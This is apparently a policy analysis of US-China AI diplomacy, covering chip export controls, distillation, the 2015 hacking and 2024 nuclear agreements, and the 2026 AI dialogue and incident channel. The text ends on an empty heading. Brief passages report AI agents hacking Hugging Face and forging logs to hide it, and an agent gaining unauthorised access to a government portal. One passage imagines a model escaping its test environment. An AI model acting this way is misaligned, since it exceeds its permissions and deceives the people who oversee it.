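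Outsiders cannot easily check such accusations, because only the American companies have the account records. A Chinese model that sounds like Claude is weak evidence of copying through false accounts, since it could have learned the style from the large amount of Claude's writing on the internet. Thousands of false accounts would be much harder to explain innocently. Nobody outside the Chinese companies knows how much worse their models would be without answers from American models.

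Chip controls do little to prevent distillation, which can reduce the computing power a developer needs. American AI companies have to catch it themselves by finding out who their customers are. Distillation also makes them reluctant to give Chinese organisations access to a strong model, even for defence.

### What the controls have done to Chinese AI

The controls have made computing power scarce in China. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan on the mainland, about three times its price a year earlier. AsiaOne reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia graphics card that complies with the export rules, at a combined list price of over $35 billion. They would hardly have ordered so many if Huawei could supply enough good chips. James wrote in August that Chinese chips had cornered the Chinese market,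 which is easier to do while two governments are keeping the main competitor out.

It is less clear how much the scarcity has slowed Chinese models. The Cairo Review treats the success of DeepSeek's models as evidence that the controls do not work. But the best Chinese models have stayed a few months behind the best American ones, and they might have caught up if their developers could have bought as many chips as they wanted. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in 2025 that DeepSeek might become a closer competitor with "arbitrarily large amounts of compute". Anthropic has an interest in saying so, but DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had already named the chip bans as his company's main problem in 2024.

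China wanted its own chip industry long before the 2022 export controls, but the controls have probably strengthened that ambition by giving Huawei customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia. Huawei is still years behind, mainly because of the separate limits on chipmaking machines. The most advanced of these machines is harder to smuggle than chips because it is the size of a bus and needs its manufacturer's engineers to keep it running.

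### Keeping chips out of the safety talks

MacCarthy and Schonander would keep export controls out of the safety talks. They also do not want either government to use the talks to limit the other's AI. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official whom they quote, agrees that the talks should leave out export controls, but he would seek agreements that put "some constraints" on China's development of AI and "modest constraints" on American capabilities. He would also tighten the controls to keep the largest possible American lead.

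Recent events give this view some support. The United States issued its rule on rented chips on a Monday, and Xi still agreed with Trump on "minimum guardrails" that Thursday. New controls evidently do not prevent an agreement in which neither side gives up much.

In practice, though, the two governments already bargain over chips. China responded to earlier controls by restricting exports of rare earths and other critical minerals, and Trump allowed H200 sales after trade negotiations. When reporters asked why the Commerce Department had been slow to restrict Megaspeed, Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have wanted to avoid a "blow up" with China, Tang reports. The personnel also overlap, since Bessent leads the AI talks and heads the Treasury, which Stan says wrote the November rule with the National Security Council.

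Keeping AI talks separate from export controls is easy enough if officials are only comparing ways to test models. It would be much harder under McGuire's plan, in which China would accept limits on its AI while the United States kept reducing China's supply of chips. Beijing would probably want something in return.

### Trading chips for restraint

The United States could offer to sell China better chips if Beijing stops its companies from publishing dangerous models. MacCarthy and Schonander think Washington should not even consider such a deal. The Chinese officials who went to Geneva in 2024 might have been interested, because they hoped to get the controls lifted.

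Offering China more H200 chips would now gain the United States very little. Beijing could have 600,000 of them by approving the imports, so it has no reason to restrain Moonshot or DeepSeek in exchange for more. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips would be more tempting, since a server that uses them sells for more than 20 million yuan in China, but they would make China just as dependent on an American supplier. Beijing would probably prefer chipmaking machines, but the United States has the most reason to withhold those, because with them China might no longer need American chips.

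If the United States sold chips as part of a deal, it would also be making its concession before it knew whether China would comply. Chips work for years after delivery, and Washington could not take them back if Beijing later let a company publish a dangerous model. The extra computing power would also help Chinese developers build stronger models. Licensing the chips in small batches would reduce the risk but not eliminate it.

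Rented computing power would suit such a trade better. Under the November rule, American officials decide which foreign data centres may serve Chinese companies on a large scale. They could approve those whose Chinese customers agree to pass a safety test before publishing a model. If a customer broke the agreement, the data centre could cut it off at once. Beijing might reasonably object that this makes its developers vulnerable to American pressure. But it has so far let them rent chips abroad, and they have few other ways to get as much computing power.

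China Books Review suggests offering access to a model instead. Anthropic's engineers would use Mythos, up to a usage cap, to look for flaws in the software of an agreed list of important Chinese firms. In return, China would promise restraint. For example, if a Chinese model overtook the American ones, Beijing would give defenders time to catch up.

This offer has an advantage over chips, because repairing a Chinese bank's software does not help anyone train a stronger model. But the bank would have to show its code to engineers from a rival country, and the analyst Paul Triolo calls Chinese access to the latest American models "politically radioactive" in Washington. The offer also loses value as Chinese models such as GLM-5.3 gain strong hacking abilities.

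### Whether Beijing sees safety as a pretext

The Cairo Review blames the controls for blocking a shared safety regime. Chinese officials have grounds for suspicion. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that the November rule would "undermine the ability" of companies from China and certain other countries to train advanced models with American chips. It gave military and intelligence reasons, but the rule also applies to civilian developers. Anthropic adds to the confusion by asking for both safety cooperation with China and tighter chip controls.

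China still agreed to the incident channel in September despite the controls. China Books Review had predicted that Beijing would see tighter chip controls as a breach of the truce that Trump and Xi reached in Busan in October 2025, but the Shenzhen meeting went ahead three days after the November rule. Beijing's patience may not last, since Chinese companies could start to lose rented computing power when the grace period ends in February.

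Suspicion is more likely to make China reject particular limits, such as a cap on total computing power, than all limits. MacCarthy and Schonander warn that Beijing would also see American pressure on open models as a way to make China less competitive.

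## Two earlier US-China agreements: commercial hacking in 2015 and nuclear weapons in 2024

China has formally given way to American pressure before. In September 2015, while the United States was threatening sanctions, Xi Jinping promised Barack Obama that the Chinese government would not steal business secrets by hacking to help Chinese companies. Keeping that promise would have required China to give up something it valued, and American officials later accused China of breaking it. In November 2024, Xi and Joe Biden agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. That agreement did not require either country to give up anything it wanted, and neither can tell whether the other is keeping it.

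### What Obama and Xi agreed about hacking

Obama and Xi announced the agreement at the White House on 25 September 2015. They agreed that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of trade secrets or other confidential business information by hacking to give companies a competitive advantage (Jones Day, *U.S. and China Agree to Collaborate in Addressing Cyber Theft Scourge*, 2015). The two governments also promised to respond promptly to each other's requests for help with cybercrime investigations, according to the official fact sheet excerpted in Akin Gump's *China-U.S. Agreement on Cyber-Theft for Commercial Gain*. They planned high-level talks on cybercrime and a hotline.

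The condition about the aim excluded most state hacking. Either government could still break into the other's ministries, or steal a fighter jet's design from its manufacturer, for military or political reasons. American complaints before the summit had covered the hacking of government databases as well as companies, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Obama announces 'understanding' with China's Xi on cyber theft but remains wary*, but the promise protected only the companies.

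The 2015 agreement also left out hackers who worked for themselves. Obama said Xi had told him that China's government could not guarantee the behaviour of all 1.3 billion people in the country, and that he completely understood (*The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China*, White House, 2015). But Obama expected China to help enforce the law against such hackers once it learned of them. He said the question now was "are words followed by actions?", and he kept the power to impose sanctions.

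According to Obama, the United States was giving up nothing, because it did not hack companies for commercial gain. Chinese officials may have thought the distinction between commercial and national security hacking suited the United States. The new agreement allowed any hacking that served national security, and in 2013 Edward Snowden, a former American intelligence contractor, had leaked documents about American hacking.

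### The pressure before the summit

*Redline Drawn* (2016), a report by the American security company FireEye, describes how pressure on China grew. In February 2013 Mandiant, an investigations firm that FireEye later bought, published evidence that a Chinese army unit had been stealing companies' secrets for years. In May 2014 the US Justice Department charged five Chinese officers, the first time it had charged a foreign government's personnel with commercial hacking. That August it charged a Chinese businessman, Su Bin, over the theft of technology related to American military aircraft.

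Next, in April 2015, Obama signed a sanctions order that let the government freeze the property of people involved in serious hacking. By September, newspapers reported that it might use the order against China. About a week before Xi's visit, Obama called the alleged theft "an act of aggression that has to stop", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit*. He told American business leaders that he was preparing measures to show China that "this is not just a matter of us being mildly upset".

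The timing suggests that the threat helped produce the promise. Many Americans had doubted that charging the officers would have any effect, since no American court was likely to try them. But FireEye thinks Beijing probably took the charges and the talk of sanctions much more seriously.

In 2015 it was fairly clear that Xi could put off the sanctions by promising to stop the theft. The chip controls, by contrast, are already in force, and the United States has not said what China could do about AI safety to get them lifted. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the idea of easing them in return for Chinese safety commitments was rejected in 2024. The controls therefore give China little reason to change its behaviour.

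### How FireEye counted the intrusions

FireEye published its report nine months after the agreement. The company used its investigations of break-ins, its monitoring service and data from its security products to track 72 groups that it suspected of working in China or for the Chinese state. It counted a compromise whenever one of these groups entered a victim's network remotely. Between early 2013 and mid-2016 it found 262 compromises, 182 in the United States and 80 in 25 other countries.

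Active compromises fell from more than 60 in February 2013 to a handful in April 2016, according to *Chinese hacking activity down sharply since mid-2014, researchers say*. Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) put the fall at 90% in two years and reported that security executives and government advisers thought China appeared to be keeping its promise.

But the decline had begun in the middle of 2014, more than a year before Obama and Xi made their agreement. FireEye saw another drop just before Xi's visit and suspected that China might have arranged it to avoid bad publicity.

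The counts are also inexact. FireEye could see only the networks it investigated or monitored. It judged which hackers were Chinese from clues such as the language settings in malicious software, the hours the hackers worked and the organisations they attacked. Hackers can fake some of these clues, though FireEye thought they usually made mistakes that gave them away. Companies often discover a break-in months after it starts, so the figures for early 2016 were probably too low when FireEye published them.

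Even if break-ins fell by 90%, theft may have fallen by less, because one well-chosen intrusion into a chip designer could yield more than 50 careless ones. FireEye described the remaining threat as "less voluminous but more focused".

### Why the hacking fell

FireEye did not treat the agreement as a turning point. It attributed the decline to several changes that were already under way:

- Xi was bringing the military's hackers under central control and cracking down on officials who used state resources for their own purposes.
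- Public reports had exposed the hackers, in some cases down to the tools they used.
- The United States had begun to charge people and threaten sanctions.

All of these except the threat of sanctions had begun by mid-2014, so we cannot tell from the date of the decline which mattered most. The countries that the hackers targeted afterwards are better evidence. Chinese hacking should have fallen in most places if Xi's reforms had simply stopped officers from hacking for private profit, but mainly in the United States if American pressure was the cause.

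Some groups do seem to have switched to targets outside the United States. FireEye describes one that apparently stopped attacking American organisations after 2014 but broke into others in Taiwan, India and Japan. NDTV's *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in the US*, a longer version of the Reuters report, lists Russian and Ukrainian military targets, Indian political groups and the Mongolian mining industry among the other targets. This shift fits American pressure quite well, but it also fits a reform that moved hackers from commercial theft to military intelligence, which is roughly what FireEye thought Xi wanted.

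The agreement probably did little to start the decline, but it may have helped prolong it, since Xi had made a public promise and Obama still had the sanctions ready.

### Whether China kept its promise

Chinese hackers kept breaking into foreign companies' networks after the summit. Between September 2015 and June 2016, FireEye saw 13 groups do so in the United States, Europe and Japan. One group gathered data on navigation software at an American technology company until March 2016, apparently to copy the files out. In April and May, three groups entered the networks of four companies connected with making semiconductors, though FireEye did not see them take anything.

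It is hard to say whether any of these intrusions broke the agreement. An accuser would have to show that the Chinese government ordered or knowingly supported the hacking, and that it was meant to help Chinese companies compete. FireEye doubted that all 72 groups had the same degree of state direction, and thought that Chinese hackers in general included contractors, patriotic volunteers and criminals as well as soldiers. It also noted that navigation technology has both military and commercial uses, so one cannot tell from the theft of such files what the thief wanted them for.

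By 2018 the American government had decided that China was in breach. In March the Office of the US Trade Representative reported that China was still supporting the hacking of American companies for their commercial secrets. In December the Justice Department charged two Chinese men with a long hacking campaign against technology companies and their customers, and said they had worked in association with China's Ministry of State Security. Deputy Attorney General Rod Rosenstein said the hacking violated the 2015 commitment. China denied the charges.

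The Trump administration had a motive to reach this conclusion, because it used the March report to justify tariffs on China. But the December charges named the hackers, described their methods, and alleged the type of theft that Xi had promised to stop. Most likely, state-backed commercial hacking fell for a few years, for several reasons, and then rose again as the pressure behind the promise faded.

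The two governments had no neutral body to settle the question, and they still disagree about the basic facts. In 2024, Biden complained to Xi about Chinese cyberattacks on civilian infrastructure. In its summary of the meeting, the Chinese government rejected the claim of "so-called" cyberattacks from China as irrational and without evidence.

A limit on open-weight models could avoid much of this trouble. Negotiators could ban an act, such as publishing a model that fails an agreed test, whatever the developer's purpose. The developer would be identifiable. China Focus estimates that about two dozen organisations in the two countries work at the true frontier, so Xi would find it much harder to say that he cannot answer for everyone in China.

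### How the Geneva talks went wrong

The expert talks that preceded the 2024 statement achieved very little. Biden and Xi agreed at Woodside, California, in November 2023 that government experts should discuss the risks of advanced AI, and the two sides met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. According to the usual account, which appears in Singer and in MacCarthy and Schonander, the United States sent technical experts and China sent diplomats.

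The attendance lists complicate this account. China's science and industry ministries sent people, as did the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates chatbots, according to *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson* (White House, 2024). The two Americans in charge, Tarun Chhabra and Seth Center, worked for the National Security Council and the State Department. The difference was clearer in the head of the Chinese delegation, Yang Tao, who ran the Foreign Ministry's department for North America, according to a Chinese summary translated by Geopolitechs.

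The two sides also wanted to discuss different things. According to four attendees cited in *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), the Chinese side dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said afterwards that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap".

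The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, while the Chinese side protested against American restrictions and argued that the United Nations should lead on AI governance. Each government then published its own summary, and neither reported any concrete result.

MacCarthy and Schonander want both countries to send senior officials together with real technical experts next time. This is sensible, but it would not have made the Geneva meeting succeed, because China's main request was for relief from export controls, which the United States would not give.

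### One sentence in Lima

On nuclear weapons, the United States had a much simpler request. It had committed in 2022 to keeping humans in control of them, and in May 2024 a State Department official urged China to make the same commitment, according to RSIS (2024), a research school in Singapore. China seemed reluctant, and in September it declined to endorse a declaration on military AI at an international summit in Seoul.

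Two months later, on 16 November, Biden and Xi met in Lima for the last time before Biden left office. According to both governments' summaries, the leaders agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They "affirmed" the need in the American summary and "stressed" it in the Chinese one, but the statement's English wording is otherwise identical in the two texts, which are reprinted in Pekingnology's *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima*. China had not made the statement before, according to The Public's Radio's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024).

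The American text continues with a sentence about developing military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner", which the Chinese text lacks. Beijing chose to publish only the part about nuclear weapons, whatever Biden and Xi said about military AI in general.

A reporter asked Sullivan how China came to change its position since Seoul. He replied that the two countries did not have this agreement at Woodside and now they did, and left the reporter "to fill in the gaps" (*On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, White House, 2024). The Seoul declaration dealt with military AI in general, so China may have objected to other parts of it while accepting this one point. Xi also told Biden in Lima that the two countries should treat each other as equals, so he may have preferred a statement by the two of them to a text for dozens of countries.

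The statement has no legal force. It comes from two summaries that the governments published separately, although Werbach writes that Biden and Xi signed an agreement. MacCarthy and Schonander more accurately say that it was not a formal agreement and that neither country made its restraint depend on the other's. They think the two sides negotiated only when and how to announce a policy that each already had. Sullivan said "No, obviously not" when a reporter asked whether he had any assurance that Donald Trump would honour the statement.

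### What the nuclear statement is worth

Neither president gave up anything he wanted. Sullivan said there was no imminent risk that anyone would hand control of nuclear weapons to AI. Xi has spent years concentrating authority over the Chinese military, so he seems very unlikely to want a machine to decide whether to use them.

The statement also didn't limit either country's weapons programme. RSIS cites an estimate that China had about 500 warheads in January 2024, up from 350 in 2021, while the United States had 3,708. Sullivan classed the Lima statement as reducing the risk of a mistake, which he distinguished from arms control, which concerns how many weapons a country has and where it puts them.

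Even as a way to prevent mistakes, the 2024 promise covers only the final decision to launch. Suppose an AI system misreads satellite data and generates a warning that missiles are on their way. If a president then orders a launch, a human has controlled the decision, and both governments have kept their word. A stronger promise would have to define how much AI may be used in detecting attacks or recommending a response.

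Compliance would be extremely difficult to check, because each government would need to look inside the systems that carry the other's launch orders, which are among the most closely guarded secrets either country has. After the Geneva talks, China-US Focus predicted that parallel statements would be hard to verify or enforce.

Sullivan defended the 2024 agreement by saying "you need to start somewhere". He thought the larger danger was that two nuclear powers with advanced AI would be unable to agree on anything in these areas. That is a fair reason to make an easy promise first, but it doesn't show whether the same governments would make a hard one.

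### Restraint without a bargain

MacCarthy and Schonander think the Lima statement could be a model for AI talks because it was not a bargain. If each government restrains itself for its own reasons, it has no cause to stop when it suspects the other of cheating, and neither side needs inspectors. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) calls this approach "AI safety in parallel" and considers it modest but vital. In *Trump Had the Chance to Address U.S.-China AI Safety*, Prescott (2026) is much less patient with the two leaders but agrees that even a parallel understanding could reduce the risk.

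Parallel restraint, in which each government sets its own policy, is probably the most realistic way to deal with loss of control, because each has its own reasons to make its companies test their models. It would work less well for open-weight models, since neither government wants its developers to lose foreign users to the other's. It would have changed nothing about commercial hacking in 2015, because China gained from stealing trade secrets and the United States said that it did not steal them anyway.

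Sheehan's approach might still change what each government is willing to do alone. A column in Jewish World Review quotes his warning that leaders who cannot see the other side's safety work "will understandably assume the worst". It also cites the research group Concordia AI, which found that the monthly number of Chinese papers on frontier AI safety grew by roughly 60% between June 2025 and April 2026. American officials who knew this might be less convinced that Chinese companies ignore safety. They could still reasonably point out that a company gives up much less by publishing a safety paper than by holding back a popular model.

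### Comparing the two agreements

| | Commercial hacking, 2015 | Nuclear weapons, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Sacrifice | China would stop state-backed theft that helped its companies; the United States said it had nothing to stop | None that either country minded |
| Checking | Victims and security companies could find intrusions, but could rarely prove who ordered them or why | Neither country can inspect the other's launch systems |
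| Pressure beforehand | Criminal charges and the threat of sanctions | A public request from the United States |
| Duration | American officials said by 2018 that China was in breach | No publicly known breach by late 2026, though one might well stay secret |
| Relations | Tense, with some cooperation | Recovering, but with Biden about to leave office |

China made the 2015 promise on commercial hacking under threat. The promise required it to give up something valuable, and it apparently went back on it within about three years. The 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons may have lasted, but neither government had much reason to break it. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes that easy agreements lead to hard ones, though with only two cases the pattern could be a coincidence.

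Like the 2015 agreement, a limit on dangerous open-weight models would require China to give up more than the United States. Compliance would be easier to check than under either earlier agreement, because publishing a model is a public act. But the United States may find it harder to pressure China again. China Focus notes that China controls roughly 70% of the world's rare earth supply and restricted exports in 2025, so it can now answer an American threat with a serious one of its own.

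Neither agreement needed warm relations. According to the Congressional Research Service, Xi's 2015 visit came at a time of tension over hacking, human rights and Chinese island-building in the South China Sea. The two presidents still made progress on climate change and military communication. By the 2024 Lima meeting, the two governments had restarted or created more than 20 channels of communication, according to the Chinese summary. But Xi was still complaining about export controls, and Biden about China's support for Russia's defence industry.

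The two leaders had to make both agreements in person, and each agreement depended partly on what the next American president thought of it. Trump was not obliged to keep Biden's nuclear statement, but the idea behind it has survived the change of president. In November 2026, AsiaOne reported that Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should be involved in military AI decisions.

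## The Trump-Xi talks on AI in 2026

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November, and they plan to meet again in Miami in mid-December. The first two meetings produced an official dialogue on AI and a plan for the two governments to warn each other about serious incidents. The Shenzhen meeting produced the understanding on military AI that Bessent described. None of this limits what an American or Chinese company may build or publish, and the governments have explained very little about how any of it will work.

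### Beijing in May

The two governments gave different accounts of the first summit. The White House's fact sheet of 17 May, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), covers Boeing aircraft, beef and rare earths but does not mention AI. Two days later Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, told reporters that Trump and Xi had discussed AI and agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue about it, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

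Guo was presumably right, since the talks did take place, but the White House evidently didn't think the agreement was worth publicizing in May. People were at least thinking about chips. According to Fudan University, the White House's first list of 16 business leaders for the trip didn't include Jensen Huang, then the head of Nvidia, but he was in Beijing for the summit.

China may care more than the United States about simply having a dialogue. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that China treated the 2024 Geneva talks partly as a way to steady the whole relationship, much as it had treated climate talks, while the American side treated them as a specialised discussion of security and technology. If Chinese officials still think this way, they can count the new dialogue as a success whatever it achieves. But the climate precedent is not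 reassuring, because China broke off those talks in 2022 over Taiwan.

### New York on 20 September

By September the two governments had more reasons to talk. The release of Mythos in April had shown what a frontier model could do to software, and in July nearly 700 AI agents built on OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face and forged logs to hide it. Chen (2026) reported in *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* that American officials wanted to discuss monitoring cyberattacks carried out by AI. They had suggested asking AI companies in both countries to "police themselves" and share information that would help prevent attacks. They also wanted to complain about distillation.

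Chinese officials repeatedly told their American counterparts that the talks were important, and saw them as one of the main results the Washington summit should produce. A blog linked to Chinese state media insisted that any limits on frontier AI should apply equally to both countries' models. That is a reasonable opening position, and more flexible than refusing all limits.

That week, at a G20 meeting on innovation in the United States, China also signed the Carolina Principles, an agreement meant to discourage new regulations written specifically for AI. This fits badly with its reputation as the government that wants AI rules. China already has many such regulations, so signing may have been a courtesy before the summit that required little of it. Still, both governments entered the talks having just endorsed a text that discourages the kind of rule a binding agreement would require.

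On Sunday 20 September, Bessent and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, met Vice Premier He Lifeng and the trade negotiator Li Chenggang at JPMorgan's headquarters. The agenda covered trade as well as AI, although Chen's sources had expected a meeting devoted to AI. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes Bessent's proposal that each government notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. Bessent presented this as a way to communicate, not as anything like a treaty.

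Greer said that the talks excluded export controls on AI chips and chipmaking machines. Li called the talks "not bad". The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), has a single sentence on AI and does not mention Bessent's proposal. But Beijing accepted a version of the proposal within a week, which was fast given that the two governments had achieved nothing in Geneva. Neither government's text on AI includes the idea that companies should police themselves.

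All four senior officials in the talks dealt mainly with trade or finance. In 2024, the National Security Council and the State Department led the US side. An advantage of the new arrangement is that Bessent and He already meet regularly and have their presidents' trust. But because the same officials handle trade, a tariff dispute could leave the AI talks without anyone to run them.

### The two September texts

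Xi made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. The White House published its text on AI late on the last evening, in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and China's State Council published its own the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* reprints the passage on AI from each.

| | American text | Chinese text |
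|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed to establish it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the "risks and benefits" of SI | To exchange views on the "risks and benefits" of AI |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Incidents | A "bilateral communication channel" for SI incidents | A "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents |

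The texts are so similar that officials must have drafted them together. Both refer to the "next" exchange, which implies that the two governments counted the New York talks as an earlier one.

The White House announced that the United States and China had agreed to call AI "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026; CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). China then published a text that used "AI" throughout. Chinese officials may have agreed only that Americans could use the term, or the White House may have exaggerated.

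The name could also cause confusion, because most specialists use "super intelligence" for a hypothetical system far more capable than any human. An official in Beijing who received a warning about an "SI incident" might not know whether it concerned such a system or ordinary AI. BigGo Finance reports that Trump and Xi discussed superintelligence again in Shenzhen without defining it.

The two militaries also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) lists this agreement separately from the summit's eight main results. Neither AI text specifies whether officials should use the military line or the new AI channel if an AI system in a warship or a drone malfunctioned.

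### What the incident channel would cover

Bessent wants each government to be able to alert the other quickly when something serious goes wrong with one of its models. Berkowitz pointed out in September that it was unclear which incidents would qualify and what each government would have to tell the other. Nearly two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements still did not identify who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after an alert.

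Neither September text includes the test Bessent had proposed in New York, that an incident be a national security event. The test would not have helped much, because each government decides for itself what threatens its national security.

The channel makes most sense for an accident that looks like an attack. Suppose an American company's model escapes its test environment and breaks into a Chinese power company. The American government would want Beijing to know quickly that nobody had ordered the break-in. A Chinese scholar quoted by the newsletter aisafetychina argues for talks partly because officials could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. Both governments benefit from sharing this information, so neither would need to force the other to do it.

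Beijing would still have to believe the warning. A government caught hacking a power company would also have good reason to blame a runaway model. Officials could make the claim more credible by sending the model's records, but those might reveal a lot about an American company's best system.

It is less clear whether the channel would cover other incidents. In June an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal. China was not the victim, so it is unclear whether the United States would have to warn it, although Chinese officials might well want to know that such a model was active on the internet. It is also unclear whether the channel would cover dangerous behaviour that a company discovered in its own tests, if the model never reached anyone else's computers.

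Open-weight models are harder still. If a criminal altered a copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro and used it against an American hospital, the hospital would find out first, and Moonshot would probably not know. Under a system in which each country reports on "its models", China would be responsible for reporting an incident that the United States learned of first. The American government could use the channel to ask for Chinese help, but neither text obliges China to give any.

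Some people have compared the channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War, but companies run most of the systems that the governments would be warning each other about. These companies sometimes take months to notice what their agents have done, so the channel will be fast only if companies report quickly to their own governments.

In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren suggest modeling AI talks on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which officers from the two countries meet to discuss safety at sea. They conclude from such precedents that Washington and Beijing can keep talks going if the meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides benefit. The September plan is narrow enough, but the governments set a date for only one further exchange.

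### Shenzhen and military decisions

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the two held hands and hugged briefly, while disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved.

The main AI result became public the next day, when Bessent gave an interview to the American business channel CNBC. According to AsiaOne, Bessent put the understanding in three ways:

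- Humans should always take part in "any military decisions that SI makes".
- AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions".
- Nobody should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved.

These are quite different promises. "Any military decisions" would include a drone's choice of a single target. An understanding about major operations would let both countries leave thousands of smaller choices to machines, including ones that start a fight. "Involved" is also vague, because it covers a commander who approves each strike and, arguably, one who only switched the system on that morning.

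It is unclear from the Chinese account of the meeting which version Xi accepted. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi asks both countries to guard against the safety risks of AI and to ensure that it "always remains under human control". The account does not mention military decisions. Xi's words are compatible with Bessent's, but he had been saying much the same about AI in general since July.

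Neither government seems to have published a text of the understanding. As of 28 November, neither had explained how it would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). By contrast, both governments published the Lima statement of 2024, in almost identical English.

There are two plausible explanations. Xi may have agreed to something specific about military AI and preferred not to publicise it. The Chinese government did something similar after the Lima meeting, when its account left out a sentence on military AI that the White House had published. Or Xi may have repeated his usual line about human control, which Bessent then described in military terms. Bessent called the understanding one of the major achievements of Trump's trip, so he had a reason to make it sound substantial. Without Chinese confirmation, it is better to treat the understanding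 as an American report of a conversation than as an agreement.

The "minimum guardrails" that BigGo Finance reported from the same meeting are even less certain. Xinhua's account does not mention them, and AsiaOne's report of the Bessent interview refers only to unspecified "other safeguards" on military use. Trump and Xi may have said something similar, but the evidence is too weak to rely on yet.

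The two leaders also agreed to draw up an action plan for what they call a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". AI would be an obvious subject for such a plan, though Xinhua does not link AI to the plan.

### The November exchange and the Miami meeting

It is unclear whether the exchange due in November took place. On 17 November, EconoTimes still described it as upcoming. There seems to be no public report since then of its date, its participants or what they discussed.

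Officials may have met without announcing it, or they may have counted the Shenzhen summit as the exchange. Bessent had told the National Committee on US-China Relations on 10 November that the summit would advance the dialogue, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But he said in the same speech that the two sides expected to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release. Specialists would need several days to do that, so two presidents could hardly have done it at a summit.

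A delay to the exchange would do little harm in itself. But Godek and Elmgren's first condition for lasting talks is that they be regular, and missing the only scheduled date would be a poor start.

Trump and Xi should meet again in mid-December, when the G20 holds its summit at Trump's golf club in Miami. AsiaOne expects the two governments to leave tariff cuts and the future of the truce to that meeting, and does not list AI as a topic. The tariff truce expires in January, so trade will probably take up most of the time. Setting a date for the next AI exchange, or naming the officials who will answer the incident channel, would be a modest but useful result.

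### What the talks left out

Four subjects that a real limit on frontier AI would involve are missing from the results so far:

- **Limits on development.** The dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development, as *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) reported. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.
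- **Chip controls.** Greer kept them out of the New York talks, and the United States tightened them three days before Shenzhen.
- **Open-weight releases.** Bessent had said that the talks would cover open-weight models, but neither September text mentions them. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro between the Washington and Shenzhen summits, and nothing in either text required anyone to warn the United States.
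- **Verification.** The September texts contain no promise of restraint that an inspector could check. The understanding on military AI does contain one, but without any way of checking it.

Leaving out chips probably made the rest easier to agree on, since the Geneva talks had stalled over them. But chips are what China most wants from the United States, so leaving them out also removed much of China's reason to offer limits of its own.

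Exchanging testing methods, as Bessent hopes to do, would come closest to filling one of these gaps. A rule on open-weight releases would need a test that both governments trust, and their experts could begin comparing tests without either government promising to act on the results.

On the scale of five levels set out earlier, the 2026 results all fall in the lower three:

| Result | Level | Position in early December |
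|---|---|---|
| Agreement to hold talks (Beijing) | A step towards an exchange of information | Led to the New York talks |
| AI dialogue (Washington) | Exchange of information | No public record of the November exchange |
| Incident channel (Washington) | Incident notification | Agreed, but no public sign that it is working |
| Military crisis memorandum (Washington) | Incident notification, between militaries | Both militaries promised to sign it |
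| Humans in military decisions (Shenzhen) | Parallel declaration, if China confirms it | Known from Bessent's account |

The table omits the "minimum guardrails" because nobody has explained what they are. They would count as a reciprocal limit if each government had promised to restrain its companies, and as a parallel declaration if both governments had only endorsed the idea of safety.

### A foundation, or talk without constraint

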